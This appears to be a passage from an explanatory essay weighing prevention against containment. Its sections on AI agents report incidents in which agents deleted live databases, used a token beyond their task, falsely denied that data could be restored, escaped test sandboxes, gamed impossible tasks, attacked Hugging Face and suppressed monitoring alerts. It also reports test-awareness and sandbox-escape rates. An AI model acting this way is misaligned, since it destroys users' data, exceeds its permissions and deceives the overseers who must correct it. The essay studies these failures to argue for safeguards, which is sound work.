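Suppose a town faces a 4% chance each year of a flood that would do $100m of damage. A levee would halve the chance, and raising the houses would reduce the damage to $40m. Each would cost $1m a year.

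| Yearly choice | Expected loss | Spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $4m | $0 | $4m |
| Levee only | $2m | $1m | $3m |
| Raised houses only | $1.6m | $1m | $2.6m |
| Both | $0.8m | $2m | $2.8m |

The town should raise the houses and not build the levee. If it does neither and relies on federal relief, its budget will include nothing for prevention or containment, but only the failure to raise the houses, which is containment, will be a mistake. If the levee were cheaper or the houses harder to raise, building the levee instead could be the better choice.

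Spending totals cannot show whether organizations underinvest in damage containment relative to prevention without estimates of what each measure would save. Healy and Malhotra's estimate combines levees with raised houses, and the federal security budget does not include losses from attacks.

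## Companies that give AI agents access to their systems

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or making purchases, with little supervision of each step. The access a company gives an agent largely determines how much damage a mistake can do. In 2025 and 2026, coding agents deleted the live databases of two small companies. Both companies at first had reason to think the data was gone for good, but they got it back from suppliers. The limits that would have stopped the deletions were cheap, and the suppliers began adding them within days.

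### What an agent can reach

OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, show how much access an ordinary subscriber can now give an agent. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for subscribers on its $100-a-month plan. On 2 December it opened them to those paying $20, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. A dot keeps working between conversations and can browse the web, send email and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the price of a TV drops by $300 a few weeks after the user buys it. The dot checks the store's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

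At work, a dot can reach much more. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* lists Google Drive, SharePoint, Outlook and GitHub, where programmers keep their code, among the services that large customers can connect to ChatGPT. A sales manager's agent might read the company's contracts and write to its customers, while an engineer's might change its software. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, dots have been on by default in eligible large organizations since 18 November, unless an administrator opts out, and each member can create one. A company with 5,000 members could have thousands of agents before anyone has decided what they should have access to.

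Dots can also sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a guide from a security news site, explains that the user approves the login, and that with the password manager 1Password, the AI model never receives the password. But the dot then stays signed in until the session expires, so one approval can cover many visits. The user has to take over for the most sensitive steps, such as transferring money or changing a password.

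OpenAI put tighter limits on purchases. With its ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews the items and total, then approves each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). The card network issues a substitute card number, so neither the shop nor the AI agent, called a dot, sees the real one. By December, US subscribers on the $20 and $100 plans could approve purchases this way (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). OpenAI expects that users will eventually hand purchases over entirely and set limits on spending, categories or time periods instead of approving each purchase.

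Constantin reports that United Airlines will block AI agents from booking tickets and that Amazon stops them from buying on its site.

### Which safeguards prevent and which contain

An agent can choose a harmful action by mistake or because an attacker tricks it. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Prevention makes harmful choices rarer, and containment limits the damage they can do.

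| Safeguard | Main purpose | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Better model | Prevention | Makes fewer mistakes |
| Instructions | Prevention | State what the agent should not do |
| Filters | Prevention | Screen out hidden instructions before the agent reads them |
| Least privilege | Containment | Gives the agent only the access its task needs |
| Separate test system | Containment | Lets mistakes damage a copy instead of live data |
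| Spending cap | Containment | Limits the loss from a payment |
| Reversible actions | Containment | Keep deleted data recoverable for a time |
| Backups out of reach | Containment | Survive because the agent's logins cannot erase them |
| Off switch | Containment | Stops the agent and withdraws its logins |

Approval by a person falls between prevention and containment. It counts as containment here because it comes after the agent has chosen an action and before the action takes effect. It works only if the person reads what they approve.

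Access limits work even when an AI agent doesn't follow its instructions. If a company tells an agent never to delete customer records, a confused or misled agent may delete them anyway. The agent can't delete them if its login doesn't have permission to do so.

OpenAI acknowledges that prevention is incomplete, which strengthens the case for containment. In a passage that Xcelcor quotes, the company says its defenses against prompt injection reduce the risk but "do not eliminate it". OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* adds that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address the problem.

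OpenAI uses safeguards for both prevention and containment. Its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a protected workspace for each dot, rules that users can set, and a separate check before a dot acts. A company adding its own limits could follow Xcelcor's advice to individuals to start with a website where a mistake would do little harm and leave the bank's website for later.

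Switching an agent off can take several steps. A user can pause a dot from its profile, but has to clear its cookies in one menu to sign it out of websites and use another menu to disconnect 1Password. A company that has never practiced this may find in an emergency that it has stopped the agent but left its sessions open. Users also can't view or delete individual items in a dot's memory, so someone who suspects that a dot has stored a malicious instruction might have to delete the dot and start again.

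### The database deletion at Replit, July 2025

Replit's customers describe an app in ordinary language, and an AI agent writes the code and runs it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days and more than 100 hours building an app this way. The agent then deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies, according to SaaStr.

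Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. SaaStr says the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters, but Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, so Lemkin's order was only an instruction. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit used the same database for previews, testing and live use, so the agent could also reach the live records directly. SaaStr had not realized this. Lemkin was relying on prevention alone to protect the data from the agent.

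Replit had backups, which are a form of containment. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that a customer could restore a whole project with one click, according to The Stack. The agent falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself, so the final loss was modest. Heise online describes the app as a demonstration that contained real data, and says that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. A customer who believed the agent could have lost the records as well. SaaStr concluded that companies should verify for themselves how they can recover data, rather than rely on an AI system's claims.

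Fortune (2025) reports that when the agent was questioned, it produced messages saying it had panicked. An AI model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence of what caused that behavior, and Lemkin had just seen the same agent give a false account of the backups. The shared database better explains why the damage reached live records.

Within 72 hours, Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones, make it easier to restore data, and add a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not change anything. Replit now states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the live database and can only read a copy of it.

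The one remaining route into the live database is through publishing. When a customer publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies any changes in the test database's structure to the live one, which can include deleted columns or tables. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a temporary copy to test them on, and waits for the customer's approval. A customer who removes a whole database by mistake has seven days to ask for it back.

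### The database deletion at PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a test environment. In Crane's account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume (a kind of virtual disk). To do this it used a token (a password for programs) that was unrelated to its task and gave full control of the company's account at Railway, its cloud provider. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

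Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that Railway stored its backups of the volume on the volume itself, and that the newest other copy was three months old. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* says the outage lasted 30 hours.

Railway first indicated that it could not recover the data, but then restored it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's off-site backups, kept for disasters such as the loss of a data center, may have made the recovery possible.

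PocketOS had a separate test environment, which Replit's customers lacked. The separation gave no protection because the agent found a token on a developer's machine, and it also worked on the live system. NotPetya exploited stored passwords in much the same way.

Railway already had an inexpensive way to undo deletions. When a person deleted a volume through its website, Railway kept the data for 48 hours. When a program sent the same command through Railway's API, the interface that software uses, Railway deleted the volume at once. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that automated scripts had always relied on the API to carry out commands directly. This was reasonable for scripts that repeat the same tested steps, but an agent using the API can choose the wrong command, as a person can. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare left a similar gap in their staged rollouts.

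Railway extended the 48-hour deletion delay to the API within days. Railway (2026) says the delay stops "a runaway script or an overeager agent" from wiping out data with one command. Railway had already built the delay for its website, and its main cost is two more days of storage, so leaving the API without it looks like underinvestment in containment.

PocketOS had underinvested too. Copying the database to a different provider every night would have cost little and limited the loss to a day's records. It is less clear whether the company could have used a token with fewer permissions, since Railway said after the accident that it was reassessing how finely customers can restrict tokens.

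The public knows about both deletions because the founders posted about them. Companies that lose data without disclosing it, or whose limits on agents work, don't make the news, so these accidents are weak evidence of how often agents cause such damage.

### What a cap on losses is worth

Suppose a company's agent takes 10,000 actions a month, and 0.1% of them, or 10, are harmful. Of those, 1% cost $1m each and the rest cost $1,000 each. The expected loss each month is:

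10 × (0.01 × $1m + 0.99 × $1,000) = $109,900

The company could buy a model that makes half as many harmful choices. It could also cap the loss from any single action at $10,000.

| Choice | Expected monthly loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $109,900 | $0 |
| Half as many errors | $54,950 | $54,950 |
| $10,000 cap per action | $10,900 | $99,000 |
| Both | $5,450 | $104,450 |

The cap saves more because about 90% of the expected loss comes from the rare $1m mistakes. If every harmful action cost $1,000, the cap would save nothing and the company should buy the better model.

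A cap also catches legitimate actions. Suppose that 500 legitimate actions a month exceed it, such as large orders from regular suppliers, and that the company sends each one to an employee for review. The cap then pays for itself only while a review costs less than:

$99,000 ÷ 500 = $198

At $60 an hour, $198 buys more than three hours of an employee's time, and most reviews should take minutes. Delay also has a cost, which could exceed the cost of the employee's time if a supplier's discount expires while an order waits. If the company has already halved the agent's errors, the cap saves $49,500 and the limit drops to $99 per review.

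Reviewers make mistakes too. With 500 legitimate requests a month, an employee would see about 25 each working day and rarely a harmful one, so they might start approving requests without reading them. If they let through one in ten of the $1m mistakes, the cap would save $89,100 and would be worthwhile only if each review cost no more than $178. A limit on each action also doesn't prevent a series of smaller errors. An agent that sends $9,000 to the wrong account 100 times loses $900,000 without reaching the cap, so the company needs a daily limit as well.

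The company could easily undervalue the cap if it relied on its own experience. The $1m mistake happens about once every ten months on average, so there is roughly a 55% chance that none will occur in the first six months. A manager who had seen only the small losses, about $9,900 a month, would conclude that halving the errors was worth about $5,000 a month and that the cap was worth nothing.

A company also has more reason to use an agent when its model improves. If the error rate halves but the company doubles the agent's work to 20,000 actions a month, there are still 10 harmful actions a month and the cap is again worth $99,000. If the company also connects the agent to larger accounts, the cap is worth more than that. The extra use offsets the better prevention, much as fuel build-up offsets fire prevention in forests.

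### How many organizations have safeguards

In a late 2025 survey, DSIT found that 31% of British businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Only 24% of that group, or about 7% of all British businesses, had cybersecurity practices for managing the risks. Among charities, 25% were using, adopting or actively considering AI, and 27% of those had such practices.

These figures are only a rough guide to companies that run agents, because they cover every kind of AI. They include firms that use a chatbot only to draft letters, and firms that were still considering AI and had nothing to contain yet. The share with any practice may be higher among companies that run agents. But a ban on pasting customers' details into a chatbot could count as a practice, and that would not have helped PocketOS.

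Companies can also contain agents with measures they adopted for other reasons. DSIT found that 73% of businesses restricted administrators' rights. An agent that works through an employee's account generally gets that employee's access, so a firm that has limited its staff has limited their agents as well. Other findings are less reassuring:

- 30% of businesses monitored what users did on their systems, so most might struggle to trace an agent's actions from their own records.
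- 74% backed up data through a cloud service, which protects them from a fire in the office but not necessarily from an agent that can log in to the same service.
- 39% had assigned roles for handling an incident. At the rest, it may be unclear who should switch off an agent that goes wrong.
- 15% reviewed the security risks from their immediate suppliers, who would include the provider of an agent. Among large businesses the share was 48%.

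Having no AI safeguards is sensible for many small firms, because an assistant that can only draft text needs little containment. It is much harder to defend when a company's agent can change live records, since a separate backup costs little. DSIT's figures don't measure how many companies without safeguards have agents that can do this.

Companies also have an everyday reason to loosen limits, because each approval takes up time the agent was meant to save. OpenAI lets users choose whether a dot asks before opening a new website. OpenAI advises against "Always allow", which turns off these requests, but an employee who chooses it saves time every day and will probably never see the harm the requests would have prevented.

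### Leaked data and shared models

Undoing an agent's actions can restore deleted files but cannot retract leaked ones. Replit's read-only copy stops the agent from damaging customers' records, but the agent can still read them. If a prompt injection made it send those records to a stranger, a backup would help no more than it does when a ransomware gang steals files. Least privilege is the best containment for a leak, because an agent cannot disclose a file it cannot open. It is also one of the more restrictive limits, since an agent that can read less can do less. *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users another option, Lockdown Mode, which is meant to curb data theft through prompt injection.

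Another weakness is that many companies rely on the same few models. Forlini reports that OpenAI now divides dots' tasks among several of its own models, which all its subscribers share. A hidden instruction that works on one of those models could be used against many companies on the same day.

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing a database in a given month. If their failures are independent, about 10 lose one each month, and a cloud provider can help them one at a time. If a single fault in a shared model causes all the losses, all 1,000 companies have a 1% chance each month of losing their databases together. The average is still 10 losses a month, but a provider that restored one customer's data in a few days could not restore data for 1,000 customers at once in that time. Companies that had counted on their provider's help would need their own backups.

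OpenAI could release new models through a staged rollout, but a weakness nobody has exploited yet would pass every stage, as CrowdStrike's bug did. Limits enforced outside the model are more dependable. A bank that blocks transfers above $10,000 will block them whichever model an agent uses, even if the same fault has affected every customer's agent.

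## AI developers and AI laws

A company that uses an AI agent can limit what the agent can access, but the developer of the underlying model decides how to test it and whether to release it. The largest developers publish policies on managing catastrophic risks, and several governments now require them to do so. Most of the measures developers commit to in these policies take place before release. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an internal test at OpenAI and broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI has since spent heavily on containment. The new laws mostly require developers to publish their plans and report incidents, but reporting an incident does not by itself limit the damage.

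### What developers promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for stronger safeguards for models with certain abilities, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. For models that might have this ability, Anthropic tries to prevent misuse by running filters that block dangerous answers, paying outsiders to look for ways around the filters, and guarding the model's weights against theft. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

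The policy includes some containment. It recommends that developers divide up their internal systems and restrict their own models' access, in case a model tries to sabotage the company's work. Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy also lists plans from 2024 for internal barriers to "limit blast radius from attacks" and for quick repairs when users get past the filters. But the policy has no section on withdrawing a released model or managing an incident. Anthropic covers some legal duties in separate documents, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

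Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers it "very unlikely" that the company's tests have missed a severe and general tendency in its models to cause harm. If they have, the report considers it only "somewhat likely" that the company's safeguards would avert a catastrophe. Anthropic is therefore more confident in its prevention than in its containment.

Anthropic has also loosened its promises about prevention. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, explains that the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones would set the pace. Competition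 weakens both prevention and containment, much as lobbying did in banking.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* are both built around dangerous abilities, such as biological and chemical ones, and thresholds for stronger safeguards. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework calls these thresholds "critical capability levels".

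### How agents escaped from a test

OpenAI tests how well its models can break into software, so it knows which safeguards each one needs. It relaxes some safeguards for these tests and contains each agent by running it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer.

The sandboxes failed in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Many had been given impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, was not paid for the investigation, but it examined only about a week of activity, and OpenAI could redact its findings.

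OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents left their first message on 12 May and reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not understand the extent of the activity. They closed the weakness they knew about and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had found another way out. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. By then the agents had also taken control of part of OpenAI's own research network.

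The damage was modest. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

Other organizations besides OpenAI had weak isolation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a misconfigured test environment and the models' willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, deliberately gave agents internet access for a test, and a few used it against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating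 dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of the work.

### OpenAI's response and California's lawsuit

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes spending on prevention, detection and containment. OpenAI now does more training to discourage harmful behavior. It has also strengthened its sandboxes and arranged its networks so that one break-in alone does not give an agent access to the internet or another internal network.

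At OpenAI, automated detectors pass suspicious activity to more powerful ones, which should alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. An attack should therefore end about an hour after detection, instead of continuing for days.

OpenAI's monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. The company also paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and said the security work brought "great cost and delays". Before July, it monitored mainly the work it considered riskiest, which left some tests unmonitored. That was a reasonable way to save money only if it had judged the risks correctly.

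Monitoring also has weaknesses. According to the lawsuit described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI said in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that its agents had slipped out of its control over 80 times in tests, though it had made only 27 of these incidents public. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major developer has identified, and cited its published reports and stronger safeguards.

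Bonta wants court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, as well as any profits from the alleged violations and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would come to:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count violations differently, but if it counted them this way, the orders and the surrender of profits would matter much more to OpenAI than the penalties.

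### What the laws require

GovAI notes that developers' voluntary frameworks were a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, which helps explain why the laws also focus on plans and assessments.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Starting in 2028, Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

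The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. An accompanying code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The European Commission can also ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine developers that refuse. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU code.

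By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

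| Measure | Main purpose | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Prevention | The three developers' frameworks |
| Published safety framework | Mostly prevention | California, New York |
| Independent audit | Mostly prevention | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Approval before release | Prevention | MONITOR Act (proposed) |
| Isolation during tests | Containment | OpenAI's rules since July 2026 |
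| Power to withdraw a model | Containment | EU |
| Incident report | Response | California, New York, EU |
| Liability to third parties | Encourages prevention and containment | SAFE AI Act (draft) |

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so a developer that noticed such an attack as it began could wait until it was over to report it and still meet New York's 72-hour deadline. Some incidents may not require a report. SB 53 defines most critical incidents by death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody. It might still qualify under a category for models that deceive their developers to get past controls, but only if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

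Reports can still help other organizations contain their own failures. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records and find its three incidents. But a first report is unlikely to explain the cause. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including a check of whether the developer's planned fixes would work, could take weeks or months, and it suggests publishing the basic facts sooner.

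The EU's power to withdraw a model can limit harm more directly, if officials are willing to use it. They might hesitate, as Swiss ministers did over Credit Suisse, because withdrawing a popular model would disrupt every business that relies on it. Liability works earlier, by giving a developer reason to count the losses of companies such as Hugging Face when it decides how much to spend on isolation.

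### When a model suspects a test

A test before release is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way in real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of cases.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and the model behaves well in all of them. If the model misbehaves with probability p each time, the chance of n good results in a row is (1 - p)^n. The developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p large enough to make this chance less than 5%. The limit comes from:

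(1 - p)^n = 0.05

With 1,000 tests, the limit is 0.3%. But if the model suspected it was being tested in 960 of them, and might have behaved well for that reason, only 40 tests show how it acts when it suspects nothing. The limit is then 7.2%, about 24 times as high.

This gives the developer much weaker evidence that failures are rare, so it has less reason to cut back on containment. It doesn't mean that the model misbehaves 7% of the time, because the model might act the same way whether or not it suspects a test, and it might suspect tests in real use too. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it can't make guarantees about a technology that may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

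Monitoring is also getting harder. AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). The model refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. Its usual safeguards were off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

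Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers locked down their systems quickly after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up. Barriers that work without anyone noticing an attack are more valuable when detection is unreliable. One such barrier is having no internet connection, but this also rules out any test that needs the internet.

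### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and run it on their own computers, and neither the developer nor a government can recall every copy.

For example, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%. This preventive measure left most of the ability in place, and someone with a copy could also train the model further on the missing material.

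Moonshot released the model on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A delay like this can work as a staged rollout whose last stage, publishing the weights, is irreversible. While a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it if users find a serious problem, but twelve days is a short time to find one. A longer delay would also make researchers and businesses wait longer for weights they use to study models and to run them without depending on a supplier.

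### Catastrophic harms and public preparedness

When a developer has no way to reduce the loss from a harm once it has happened, it should spend its money on prevention, because another dollar of containment would save almost nothing. For example, if a model helped someone make and release a dangerous virus, switching the model off the next day would not stop the epidemic.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development overall. These are mainly ways to make a catastrophe less likely rather than to limit the damage from one, although evaluators inside a company could also check the company's containment measures.

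Even when a developer can't contain a harm, society may be able to reduce it. Hospitals can stockpile protective equipment, governments can arrange to produce vaccines faster, and software companies can prepare to repair flaws quickly. These measures can reduce harm from any developer's model, including models with published weights.

Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does is:

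1 - 0.99^10 = 9.6%

If one careful developer halves its own risk, the total falls only to 9.1%. A public measure that reduced the damage from any such catastrophe by a tenth would lower the expected loss by about twice as much. If all ten developers halved their risk, the total would fall to 4.9%, a much larger gain than from the public measure. This supports industry-wide prevention rules, but while a country can prepare its own hospitals, it can't impose such rules on foreign developers.

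Anthropic's policy makes a small contribution to preparedness. For models that could help create new biological or chemical weapons, the company plans to identify the most worrying threats and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them early. It has less reason to pay for vaccines or equipment itself, since most of the benefit would go to the public.

Raschka calculates that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in December 2026. If that gap holds, a government that waits to see a dangerous ability in a closed model may have only about three months to prepare before anyone can download a model with that ability.

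## Explanations tested against the cases

The way organizations work explains the shortage of containment in these cases better than the common view that people would rather stop a failure than plan for one. A security team can often buy prevention by itself but needs other departments' help to contain damage. When somebody else will pay for the largest losses, an organization has little reason to reduce them. Most laboratory experiments don't support the view that people prefer prevention, and economic theory suggests that cautious buyers should lean toward containment.

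### The cases side by side

| Case | Who pays for containment | Who suffers without it | Daily cost of containment | Did they fund prevention? | What changed spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided networks | The company | The company and its customers | Rules to maintain, risk of outages | Usually | Payment-card rules, in part |
| Ireland's health service | The service | Patients | Small for the basic steps | Poorly | The 2021 attack |
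| CrowdStrike and Cloudflare | The supplier | Mostly customers | Slower changes | Yes | Their own outages |
| Fuel breaks and planned burns | Mostly governments | Residents and people downwind | Smoke, crews' time | Yes | A 2024 bond in California; federal work fell in 2025 |
| Vents at nuclear plants | Plant owners | Mostly neighbors | Small once built | Yes | Fukushima, then an order |
| Ring-fenced banks | The banks | Depositors and taxpayers | Duplicate management, dearer funding | Too little before 2008 | The financial crisis, then a law |
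| Factories | The firm | The firm | Storing spare parts and stock | No | A training game, which raised prevention |
| AI agents at small companies | The company and its suppliers | The company and its customers | Approvals, narrower access | Partly | Deleted databases |
| OpenAI's security tests | OpenAI | Other companies | Slower research, more computing | Partly | The attack on Hugging Face |

Most of these cases became well known because something went wrong. A company that bought offline backups in an ordinary year would not appear in the table, so the last column exaggerates how often spending changes only after a disaster.

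### Good prevention, and too much faith in it

Good prevention lowers the value of containment, so some organizations are right to spend little on it. Filters at American nuclear plants are the clearest example, because meltdowns were so unlikely that a filter would have cost twelve times what it was worth. A small British shop that never writes a response plan is probably right as well.

Good prevention cannot explain why Ireland's health service underinvested in containment, because its prevention was poor and it had rated a cyber incident as 75% likely. If organizations cut containment because their prevention was good, those with the best prevention should have the least containment. In Britain, however, large businesses are ahead of small ones on both. This is compatible with the expected-loss formula, because a large business has more to lose and so gains more from both. But it is not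 evidence that good prevention reduces investment in containment.

Organizations can also overestimate their prevention. CrowdStrike trusted its earlier tests, and Jason Lemkin trusted an instruction to Replit's agent. In a laboratory experiment, Mouminoux, Plantier and Rullière (2024) found that participants bought less insurance when they knew they could act later to make a loss less likely. Those who had cut their insurance did not then try harder to prevent the loss. The experiment tested insurance rather than containment, but a company could make a similar mistake if it put off offline backups because it planned to install updates faster, and then did neither.

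The more containment costs, the less a firm has to underestimate its risk to reject containment wrongly. In the worked example, containment cost $1m a year, halved a $50m loss and broke even at a 4% risk. A firm whose true risk was 5% would wrongly reject it after estimating the risk at 3.9%. If containment cost only $50,000 a year, it would break even at 0.2%, and the same firm would have to underestimate its risk by a factor of 25. Overconfidence is therefore a plausible explanation for why Cloudflare delayed staging every configuration change, which took months of work. It is a poor explanation for why PocketOS had no separate nightly backup, which would have cost very little.

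### Costs that come every day

Containment burdens a company every day but benefits it only when something fails. Staff have to maintain traffic rules, staged releases reach users later, and an AI agent that asks for approval interrupts people's work. Similarly, planned burns send smoke over a town in spring to prevent worse smoke in a later summer.

But prevention can be a daily nuisance too. Employees have to complete a second login step repeatedly, yet in Omdia's survey this measure was about three times as common as micro-segmentation, which is a form of containment. Only a third of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates, another preventive measure, within 14 days. Daily inconvenience seems to explain which preventive and containment measures organizations put off, but not why they would favor prevention.

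Some neglected containment measures cost almost nothing from day to day. Railway's delay on deletions by programs required only two days of storage. A hospital system's ranked list of computer systems costs nothing on most days.

### What managers can show for the money

A firewall might block 10,000 connection attempts a day, and the security team can report that number to the board. It overstates the firewall's value, since most of those attempts would have failed anyway. A boundary inside the network might do nothing visible for five years and then confine one intruder. Nobody would know how far that intruder would otherwise have gone, so the team would have no comparable number to report.

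Counting blocked attempts helps only prevention that faces frequent attempts. Nobody can count the floods that a levee stopped in a dry decade or the breakdowns that maintenance avoided. The factories Repenning and Sterman studied promoted people who fixed breakdowns, and the voters Healy and Malhotra studied did not reward preparedness. Larry Ponemon even thought that companies found containment easier to account for than prevention. In factories and flood control, the difficulty of showing results therefore harms prevention at least as much as containment.

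A manager may also worry that asking for recovery money will sound like admitting that the defenses will fail. Gavin Ashton's complaint about "defeatist wisdom" after the Maersk attack suggests that some security staff dislike planning for failure. None of the cases includes a record of anyone refusing containment for this reason, but managers would be unlikely to write it down, so the lack of records doesn't rule it out. The nuclear industry is a counterexample, since it openly plans for meltdowns.

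### Work that belongs to no department

A security department can usually install a firewall without much help. But to divide a network, it needs the infrastructure team to change equipment and every other department to say which connections they use. Ranking a hospital's computer systems requires doctors as well as engineers, because doctors know which systems patients can't wait for. Each group does some of the work, but none would get the credit if the plan succeeded.

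This explanation fits the computer cases well. Akamai found the same lack of accountability for segmentation, and Cloudflare left individual teams to stage configuration changes until it built Snapstone. In Ireland, the fact that nobody was responsible for calling a few meetings explains the missing list more convincingly than the cost does.

This explanation doesn't fit PocketOS, a small company whose founder could have ordered a separate backup himself. It also explains little about vents or ring-fences, because regulators decided who had to build them.

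### Losses that fall on somebody else

If an organization bears only a share s of the loss from a failure, it will keep spending on prevention and containment until:

-p'(x)sL(y) = 1

-p(x)sL'(y) = 1

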